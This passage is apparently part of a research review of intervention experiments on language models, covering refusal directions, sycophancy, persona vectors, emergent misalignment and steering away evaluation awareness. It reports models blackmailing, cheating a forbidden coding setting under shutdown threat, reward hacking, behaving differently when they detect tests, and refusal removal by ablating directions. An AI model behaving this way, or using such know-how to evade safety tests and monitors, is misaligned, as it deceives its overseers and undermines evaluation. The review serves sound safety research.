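Another challenge to the 2024 result concerns the number of directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging over prompts. They looked for directions that cause refusal when added, and that prevent it when removed without changing replies to harmless prompts.

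They found cones of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all sums λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, where the *b*'s are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions, and they tested 256 directions sampled from each. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, but it held up better in larger models, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions.

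A cone alone does not prove that refusal has several mediators. Suppose refusal depends only on the reading along one direction *u*, in the middle of the cone. Each basis vector *b* then has a cosine of 1/√*n* with *u*, so adding a vector along any *b* raises the reading on *u* by 1/√*n* of the vector's length, which is 71% in a two-dimensional cone and 45% in a five-dimensional one. Every direction in the cone would therefore cause refusal if added strongly enough, even though *u* is the only mediator.

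Removal better distinguishes a single mediator from several mechanisms. If the activations lie along *u*, removing a single *b* lowers the reading on *u* by only 1/*n*, or a fifth in five dimensions. If there is a single mediator, removal should therefore become less effective in larger cones, at least near the edges. The experimental results roughly match this, but they would also be expected if a model had only a few separate mechanisms.

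Wollschläger and colleagues tested for separate mechanisms more directly. They first showed that perpendicular directions can still interact. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer,

cos(*x*, λ) = cos(*x* with μ removed, λ) and cos(*x*, μ) = cos(*x* with λ removed, μ),

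where *x* is the activations and each removal also applies to all earlier layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that are approximately independent in this sense and still affect refusal more than random vectors do. Each further direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the average-difference direction. If they were all versions of one mechanism, removing one should have reduced the effect of removing the others. The combined effect is therefore good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the searches were not fully independent. All the searches used the same target replies, which had been produced with the help of the average-difference direction. The searches also enforced independence only at the last token and only for harmful prompts.

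Removing the optimised directions had smaller side effects. Across seven models, removing the average-difference direction from 2024 lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised direction. The average-difference direction therefore probably carries some information that refusal doesn't need.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline requests because they lack information or can't do what the user asks. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets concern hate speech or help with crimes, while others contain incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a human, or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

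The directions differed considerably, but adding them had almost the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. On a test set where Gemma refused half of the harmful and half of the benign prompts without steering, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Such strong steering leaves little room for differences, but weaker steering also raised both rates in parallel. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

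The directions did affect the wording of the replies. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues compare the set of directions to a single knob that controls whether the model refuses, although the directions differ in how they make it refuse.

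Removing directions gave a less uniform picture. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that the models no longer refused, in percent.

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one set of prompts (lowest to highest) | 0–14 | 14–39 | 1–74 |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 81 | 70 | 87 |

The bottom row supports the idea of a shared component, because the mixture is also a single direction. The top row shows that a direction from one kind of refusal often misses much of what other kinds depend on.

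One result from Joad and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the rest. When they examined each category separately, removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety. On the mixed test set used for the table, removing the same kind of direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals. The effect of a refusal direction evidently depends heavily on the prompts and the details of the intervention.

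### Interchange interventions

Three studies from 2026 used activations from real prompts instead of a fixed steering vector.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests something close to the reverse replacement, from harmless prompts into harmful ones. On 32 harmful prompts, it replaced the part of the activations typical of harmful prompts with the average for harmless ones. When it did this at the layers where the two kinds of prompt were easiest to tell apart, Gemma-2-2B complied with only 22% of the prompts and Llama-3.1-8B with only 16%. The intervention worked better at other layers. As with probes, how well a layer separates harmful from harmless prompts is a poor guide to how much intervening there affects refusal.

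Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between the two prompts in each of 120 matched pairs, one sensitive and one harmless. The sensitive prompts were harmful requests or, for Qwen3-8B, questions about topics that are politically censored in China. Frank measured the probability the model assigned to the normal answer to the harmless prompt. Replacing a head's output on the sensitive prompt with its output on the harmless one tests whether the effect needs that head (necessity). The opposite swap tests whether the head can produce the effect alone (sufficiency). The table shows the results for the best head in each model, as a percentage of the total difference between sensitive and harmless prompts.

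| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.5 | 1.3 |

The effect in Qwen was far larger than expected by chance, but all of these numbers are small. In a separate test with human raters, intervening on the best head in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, reduced refusals only from 33 out of 33 to 32. Intervening on ten heads in different layers reduced them to 8. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. Frank concludes that a head in the middle layers triggers refusal and many later ones amplify the signal.

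*SafeEvo* (2026) also locates refusal in a set of components. Disabling a sparse circuit reduced the refusal rate to between 0% and 0.63%, while disabling the same number of random components had much less effect. Such a circuit could produce the refusal direction, so the two explanations don't necessarily conflict.

Reblitz-Richardson ran the most detailed interchange study, to find out what information refusal depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and 42 pairs of closely matched requests, with one morally acceptable request and one unacceptable request in each pair. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the model's moral information in one request with that from the other, a few directions at a time, and measured how far two internal readings shifted, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The table gives each shift as a share of the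 shift from a full replacement.

| Number of moral directions replaced | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Replacing random directions had almost no effect. Moral judgement kept changing as more directions were replaced, but refusal levelled off near 0.33, the value for a single direction representing harm. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on the model's representation of harm and not on the rest of what it represents about morality.

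That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. The single harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, and most of the remainder is unexplained. With 42 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. The experiment also used an internal reading as its outcome, because OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in the test, too few to measure the effect on its replies.

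Results differed in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while replacing the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on moral information beyond harm. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive.

The same contrast appeared when Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction and tested moral judgement, a rare isolation test for refusal. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to 0% and judgement scores hardly changed (0.75 and 0.73). In Llama-3.1-8B, judgement accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Refusal apparently shares more of its mechanism with moral judgement in Llama than in OLMo, so a good isolation result in one model can't be assumed to hold in another.

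### Both links for each proposed variable

The table below shows the evidence for each main candidate on four points: the link from harm to the variable, the link from the variable to refusal, isolation, and uniqueness. "No evidence" means that the experiments above do not address that point.

| Proposed variable | Does it respond to harmfulness alone? | Does refusal follow it? | Is other behaviour left alone? | Is it the only such variable? |
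|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference refusal direction | No. Its reading follows the decision to refuse, even when the request stays harmful | Yes, when added or removed, but weakly in Llama-2 with its system prompt | Mostly. TruthfulQA scores fall, and so does moral judgement in Llama-3.1 | No. Optimised directions also work |
| Harmfulness direction | Partly. It tracks harm when harm and refusal differ. No evidence for tone or topic | Yes, when added or removed | No evidence, apart from answers about harm, which should change | Unlikely. Harmfulness directions differ between types of risk |
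| Independent refusal directions | No evidence | Yes, with a weaker effect for each further direction | Mostly. The optimised direction lowers TruthfulQA scores less | No. There are several by design |
| Directions for kinds of refusal | No. Some come from requests that are not harmful | Yes, when added. Often weakly when removed | No evidence beyond changes in wording | No. They share a component |
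| Attention heads | No evidence for harm alone | Barely for one head. Strongly for ten heads in Phi-4-mini | No evidence | No. The effect is spread over many heads |

The table has many more entries in the columns on behaviour than in the one on harmfulness. Most researchers started with prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and tested what the resulting direction could do. Few have varied tone, topic or language while holding harm fixed, as the image researchers did with shape and colour. The matched requests in the interchange studies are a step towards this.

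### Mechanism or handle

There is a good case for calling the direction the mechanism of refusal. Across 13 models of widely varying size, removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, with little damage to the models' general abilities. At least one successful attack also lowers activation along this direction, so the direction matters in ordinary runs of the model and not only when researchers intervene. Different directions derived from 11 kinds of refusal have nearly the same effect on whether a model refuses, which points to a common final step.

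The dimensionality of the activations is also consistent with refusal having a common final step. In four models, Reblitz-Richardson found that the activations just before the reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at earlier positions. Different reasons for refusing may all have to act through these few dimensions. On this view, harmfulness is an earlier cause of refusal, so finding it elsewhere in the network does not count against a common final step.

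Two results support the view that the direction is one of several ways to control refusal. The independent directions change refusal while leaving the original one almost unaffected, and Llama-2 mostly continued to avoid harmful answers without the direction when its system prompt was present. Both are examples of the other routes to refusal that Joshi and colleagues warn about. There is also a mathematical argument, for steering vectors in general, that different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

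The evidence favours the second description. If the direction were *the* mechanism, removing it should stop refusals of every kind and under every system prompt, and it does neither reliably. But "one handle" understates how much the different kinds of refusal have in common. It would be more accurate to say that many refusals share a late signal, that the 2024 direction captures much of this signal in many models, and that harmfulness is one of several things that can trigger it.

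## Intervention experiments on sycophancy, personas and awareness of testing

Refusals are fairly easy to count because most begin with a stock phrase. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can shape a whole reply without depending on any particular word, so experimenters need another way to score it.

### Choosing attention heads by their effect on whole answers

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use the probability of a complete reply. For sycophancy, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts asking for a critique of a haiku. The user loves the haiku in one prompt of each pair and hates it in the other. A sycophantic model praises the haiku in the first case and criticises it in the second.

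They saved both replies and ran the model on the "love" prompt again, replacing the output of one attention head, *Z*, with its output on the "hate" prompt. The head's score is

log P(critical reply | love prompt, *Z* from hate prompt) − log P(favourable reply | love prompt, *Z* from hate prompt).

This differs from an indirect effect only by a constant, which is how much the model prefers one reply to the other without any replacement. The constant is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The researchers then steered only the few percent of heads with the highest scores.

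They compared these heads with random heads and with heads chosen by a linear probe. A second language model judged the steered replies, and a reply counted as a success only if it clearly found more flaws than the original reply and was fully relevant and fluent. The table shows the success rate for sycophancy when steering with the difference in means, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

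| Model | Heads chosen by mediated effect | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Choosing heads by mediated effect helps, but steering random heads already achieves most of the gain. In one setting, steering a random 3% of the heads succeeded every time. The advantage also depends on the steering method. When the researchers overwrote the heads with a scaled average, the heads chosen by the probe did as well as those chosen by mediated effect in Qwen and better in SOLAR (0.61 against 0.46).

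It is doubtful that the intervention reduces sycophancy at all. The prompts in a pair differ only in the user's opinion of the poem, so the replacement carries over that opinion. The model then responds as if the user disliked the poem, and its criticism may be just as sycophantic as the praise it replaces. One could check this by steering the model in the same way on prompts where the user hates the poem. The model should become kinder on these prompts if the intervention reduces sycophancy, but stay harsh if the intervention only conveys that the user is unhappy.

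The effect transferred poorly to a separate set of prompts in which experts share an opinion on language technology, where steering succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time. Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and tended to lower them most when it targeted the smallest sets of well-chosen heads. Steering all heads gently worked about as well on the original prompts and barely lowered MMLU scores, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. Finding the heads that mediate a behaviour may therefore be more useful for understanding it than for controlling it.

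### An anti-sycophancy direction and 960 alternatives

Comparisons with random directions need as much care as comparisons with random heads. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B as a difference in means. They compared it with 960 other directions by measuring how far each shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers on 128 questions.

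They set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. Vectors of equal length would not do this, because a model is more sensitive to changes along some directions than others.

The alternatives came from three families of 320 directions each. The first contains random directions. The second contains random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, Luo and colleagues took the difference between the two examples in each training pair, flipped its sign with probability one half, and averaged the results. This randomizes which example in each pair is treated as sycophantic but otherwise builds the direction in the same way.

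The anti-sycophancy direction had an average effect of 4.23. The table shows how the alternatives compare and how many of them resemble this direction.

| Family | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Number above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Mixtures of high-variance directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

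The direction passed the comparisons with the first two families but failed the one with the third, where the corrected p-value was 0.016 and the threshold, set in advance, was 0.01.

Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. In a space with about 5,000 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to any given direction, so beating them is a weak test. The random-sign controls can instead be too similar to the original direction. If the difference between the examples were the same vector *d* in every pair, averaging with random signs would give a multiple of *d*, and adjusting its strength would make the control either *d* or its exact opposite. Real pairs vary more than this, but all four directions that beat the original had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were close to copies of it.

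Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the direction under test. Within the random-sign family, the rank correlation between this similarity and the effect was 0.94. This correlation is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents only sycophancy.

The average also includes some failures, since steering shifted the preference the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. On independent data, the shift in preference reappeared in Qwen, but the model's choices did not reliably become more accurate. A direction for continuing English text in French passed the test in both Qwen and DeepSeek models, which shows that the test can be passed.

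### Persona vectors and misaligned characters

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also studies sycophancy, along with evil and making up facts, in two small open models. A persona vector is a pattern of activity that controls a character trait. To find one, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first.

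Adding a vector produced the trait, and the model's activation along the vector just before a reply predicted how strongly the reply would show it. This is some evidence that the vector both tracks and controls the trait. The side effects depended on when the researchers intervened. Subtracting the vector from a finished model reduced the trait but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training on flawed data kept the model from acquiring the trait and did little harm to its abilities. A plausible reason is that the vector already supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

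Steering vectors taken from one kind of prompt often work less well on another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits became much weaker when the model had to summarise texts or write emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the output less coherent, regardless of the combination method. Effects are also difficult to compare across papers. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark of 17 datasets, notes that even studies of the same behaviour use different prompts and criteria for success.

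Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also accidentally change its character so that it gives malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, a team at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's sparse-autoencoder features before and after such training. The feature that most strongly controlled the change activates on morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

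This is stronger evidence than steering alone, because the same feature responds to a recognisable kind of text, becomes more active after the harmful training, and changes behaviour when someone intervenes on it. But the label "morally dubious character" is still a researcher's summary of the texts that activate the feature most.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) produced a similar change without fine-tuning the model under test. A steering vector derived from a narrow task caused broad misalignment, and the harmful replies were more coherent and easier to act on than those of fine-tuned models. The vector badly fails the isolation test as a vector for the narrow task, but broad misalignment is the expected effect of a vector for a general character. The severity and stability of the effect varied considerably between models.

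### A reproduction of feature steering

OpenAI's interpretation depends on inferring a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined how reliable this is in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They took experiments that Anthropic had published on Claude 3 Sonnet and repeated them on Llama-3.1 8B, using public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model had written a label for each feature.

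The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labelled as mentions of coffee responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Weakening it removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also worked as labelled.

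With other features, the outcome depended on the strength in unexpected ways.

| Label of the feature | Prompt | No steering | Increasing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

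Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect. Context was another problem. A feature labelled as references to wine and coffee did not respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

The coffins in the title come from a feature in layer 29 that was labelled as references to coffee but responds to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

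Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that the feature in this last example responds to "coff" and controls "coff", so both links hold and only the label is wrong. Better labels, based on what a feature does as well as on what activates it, would fix many of the failures in the study. The study also covers only one fairly small model and uses hand-picked examples, while Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features.

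The steering method may also explain part of the fragility. As Ronge and colleagues describe it, the strength multiplies the feature's current value, so the same strength changes the feature by a different amount on each prompt and has no effect where the feature is inactive. Anthropic had instead set features to a multiple of their maximum value. Each entry in the table also comes from a single continuation, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be a sampling accident that any small disturbance would have caused.

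Ronge and colleagues argue that failures this easy to find should worry people about a method meant for safety-critical use, though they don't estimate how common such failures are. Their argument is a convincing reason not to trust a label such as "deception" without testing it, but it is much weaker against a feature that someone has tested on new prompts, at several strengths and against suitable controls.

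### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. Developers have therefore tried to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers steered the model along sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluation, and along differences between sentences that introduce a scenario as real and those that introduce it as fiction. Claude then remarked less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later commentary, gives the increase as 0% to 8%.

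The results for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 were milder. Anthropic found that suppressing the representations modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the system card, that the steering mainly reduced awareness the model put into words and had much less effect on unspoken awareness. The modest increase could therefore be an underestimate.

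Anthropic also offers a less worrying explanation. Checking whether a request is a test might be part of how Claude recognises attempts at misuse, both in evaluations and with real users. Suppressing the representation would then make Claude more cooperative with misuse in the laboratory, but the safeguard would still work after release.

Suppose, for example, that a model helps with 1% of harmful requests when its reading for "this is a test" is high and with 9% when steering makes it low. If steering changes nothing else, and the reading is high for a share *q* of real harmful requests, the model will help with 1% × *q* + 9% × (1 − *q*) of them. This is 9% if *q* = 0 and 1.8% if *q* = 0.9. The steering experiment provides the 1% and 9% figures, but estimating *q* requires readings from real misuse attempts. Mowshowitz thinks this hypothesis should not be hard to test.

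It is also unclear whether the steering works by suppressing awareness. A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a Chinese model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a control vector, derived from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the awareness vector did.

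When steered towards "bottom shelf", the model typically resorted to blackmail. When steered towards "top shelf", it often said that it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. The team monitored scores in mathematics and function calling to check that steering had not just impaired the model's general abilities.

This undermines the use of unrelated vectors as neutral baselines, but whether it undermines the original hypothesis is less clear. The shelf vector changed how often the model said it was being tested and how often it chose blackmail, in opposite directions. That would be expected if awareness of testing restrains the model and the vector happens to affect awareness, but also if the vector affected the two separately. In another case, steering made the model mention tests less often and also behave better in the replies that did not mention them, which does not fit the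 simplest version of the hypothesis. The effects also did not always grow steadily with steering strength, so results from a single strength can be misleading.

The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation. It also tried vectors for a test's apparent purpose, such as safety or capability, and these seemed at least as effective in preliminary results.

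### A model with a known difference between tests and deployment

The results on Claude and GLM-5 can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows how either model would have behaved if it had taken the scenario to be real. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* solves this by training a model to behave differently in evaluations and in deployment. The researchers trained it on documents stating that it adds type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, then reinforced this habit with further training. Steering made the model write code as if deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. They computed the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit.

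This is the best evidence that steering can reveal behaviour that a model shows only outside tests. But using type hints is a simple habit that the researchers installed on purpose, and a disposition that emerges in ordinary training may be harder to reveal this way.

Changing the prompt can also change awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* compared open models on scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour and found that most models' outputs almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Changing the prompt can't isolate a mediator, but it doesn't push the activations into unusual states. If the prompt change and the steering vector have the same effect on behaviour, the evidence that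 awareness influences that behaviour is stronger.

Newer system cards suggest that finding a variable inside a model still does not show that it controls behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour. Its assessment of Mythos 5 reports that the model does not always put its awareness of testing into words, and concludes from internal evidence that the model internally represents some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, the representation of wrongdoing does not prevent the action, and a detector for it would be more useful than a method that only strengthens it.

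Anthropic already uses features as detectors. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that checks training transcripts for features related to deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), distress and awareness of evaluation. Such monitoring needs only the link from concept to feature. It may become more necessary because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

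### Graders and emotions

Models may also behave differently depending on who they expect to grade them. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a vector computed from 270 pairs of prompts contrasting an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage. In a blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement in alignment.

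A commenter on the post noticed that the pairs differed both in who does the grading and in whether the grader judges correctness or quality. The commenter separated these two directions and also tested a random vector of the same length. The table gives results for steering away from and towards the automated grader at a strength of 0.1. The first two columns are rates of misaligned behaviour, and the third is a measure of reward hacking.

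| Vector | Murder | Leaking documents | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 13 / 23 |
| Who grades | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 12 / 23 |
| What they judge | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 18 / 17 |

The original vector seems to have affected different behaviours through different components. The component for who does the grading accounts for the change in reward hacking but has no effect on murder or leaking. The component for what the grader judges has a large effect on murder and leaking, so it is misleading to say that "steering towards automated grading" caused the murders.

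The random vector changed the rate of leaking by 16 points, as much as the original vector did, though in the opposite direction. All the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per cell. With so few runs, a 16-point difference could easily be chance, but the original vector's 34-point difference for murder could not. With the original vector, TruthfulQA scores were 0.870 in one steering direction and 0.823 in the other, while with the random vector they hardly changed.

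Steering emotions can have equally large effects. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* tested Gemma-2-2B in a scenario where it had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. The model could solve the problem honestly or use a forbidden setting to fake a solution. It cheated 26% of the time without steering, 44% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 4% when steered in the opposite direction.

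This result is the opposite of what we would expect if desperation caused cheating. A less anxious model may be less reluctant to break rules, but the result also fits other explanations, including a general change in how cautiously the model acts. Steering on authorisation (whether the model has permission) also changed the rate of cheating. Since two different concepts affect the same behaviour, a large effect from steering on emotion does not show that emotion normally determines whether the model cheats.

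### What an audit may conclude

If an auditor suppresses a well-behaved model's representation of being tested and the model starts to blackmail people, the auditor can conclude that a modest internal disturbance is enough to produce blackmail in this scenario. This is worth reporting even if an unrelated vector, such as one about bookshelves, has the same effect, because a model whose good behaviour is so easily disrupted is not very safe.

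Before attributing the change to awareness, the auditor should check that other vectors that disturb unrelated text equally have smaller effects, and whether those vectors themselves change awareness. The representation should also distinguish new tests from real use, even when the tests resemble ordinary work. Estimating the risk after release also requires *q*, or a similar measure of how often the representation is active when the same temptation arises in real use.

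If behaviour does not change, the model may be safe whether or not it recognises the test. But the steering may also have failed to remove the awareness, as it partly did in Opus 4.6, or the same information may remain elsewhere in the model. Measuring awareness with a second method after the intervention can help detect both problems. Running the same procedure on a model known to behave differently in tests and deployment, such as the one trained on type hints, shows whether the procedure can reveal such a difference.

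The number of runs limits the conclusion too. If a steered model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. An auditor who has made these checks may say that the model's good behaviour in the tested scenarios does not appear to depend on the representation, and that the rate of misbehaviour under steering is probably below that limit.

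## Confounding in prompt sets and in the interventions themselves

An auditor who suppresses a model's awareness of being tested assumes that the steering vector represents that awareness and little else. The intervention rules out ordinary confounding, but it cannot by itself show that this assumption is true.

The researcher changes the activations from outside, so no hidden common cause can produce a false effect. If refusals rise from 2% to 60% when the researcher adds a vector *v*, then adding *v* caused the rise, and anyone can rerun the model to check.

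Confounding becomes a problem again when the researcher interprets the vector *v*. Even if adding *v* causes refusal, the claim that the model's representation of harm causes refusal also requires *v* to represent harm and nothing else that affects refusal. Researchers usually label the vector based on the prompts that produced it, and those prompts can differ in many ways besides harm. The intervention may also change more than the researcher intended.

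### Prompts that differ in several ways

Most steering vectors are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts, so anything that differs systematically between the sets ends up in the vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. This pair is meant to isolate formality, but the requests also differ in medium and in the relationship to the reader. A pair for truthfulness contrasts a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible details. A model that makes up details when asked is following instructions, which is not the same as being dishonest.

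Suppose that formality adds a vector *f* to the activations, and that writing an email adds a perpendicular vector *m* of the same length. If every formal prompt asks for an email and every informal one asks for a text message, the difference between the two sets' mean activations is *f* + *m*, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't separate the two vectors. If 90% of the formal prompts and 10% of the informal ones ask for an email, the difference is *f* + 0.8*m*. Its cosine with *f* is fairly high, at 0.78, but steering along it still moves the activations four-fifths as far towards email as towards formality.

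*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for an image generator, computed from prompts that mostly contrasted young women with old men. Steering along it changed people's gender as well as their age. If most of the harmful prompts in a set were informal, a direction computed from them would similarly mix harm with tone. A change of tone is easier to overlook than a change of gender in an image, especially when the experimenter counts only refusals.

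A contrast between a model's successes and failures can be confounded too. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models that were poor at recognising contradictions usually failed by answering "entailment". On these items, the contrast between success and failure was therefore almost the same as the contrast between answering "contradiction" and answering "entailment". A vector computed from this contrast can raise accuracy on contradictions simply by making the model answer "contradiction" more often.

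The paper's test for this, Cross-Rule Transfer, applies the vector to rules that the model already handles well. If the vector repaired the model's reasoning, it should barely reduce accuracy on those rules, but one version reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%. The same confound will arise in any two-way classification task where the model's errors fall mostly in one class.

### Directions that follow the answer letter

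Researchers often evaluate steering with multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but introduce another possible confounder, the letter of the answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, in *What Does Activation Steering Control*.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. To compute each direction, they took the activations just before the model's answer and averaged the differences between matched situations. In these prompts, answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a direction towards "expected" should favour A if it represents the judgement and C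 if it represents the letter.

The table shows how far steering shifted the models' preference from the source answer to the target answer, in log-probability. The numbers are averages over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The middle column gives the shift between the two labels' original letters, and the last column gives the shift between their current letters.

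| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift by original letter | Shift by current meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

Steering would have looked very successful if tested only with the original letters. With other letters, the effect mostly followed the letter rather than the intended label, and in two cases steering moved the model away from that label.

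The labels' meaning does seem to have some effect. Every label has a new letter in the last two rows. If the direction only moved probability from one original letter to the other, and the third letter stayed halfway between them, the labels would shift by about −1.5 in both rows. The measured shifts are closer to zero.

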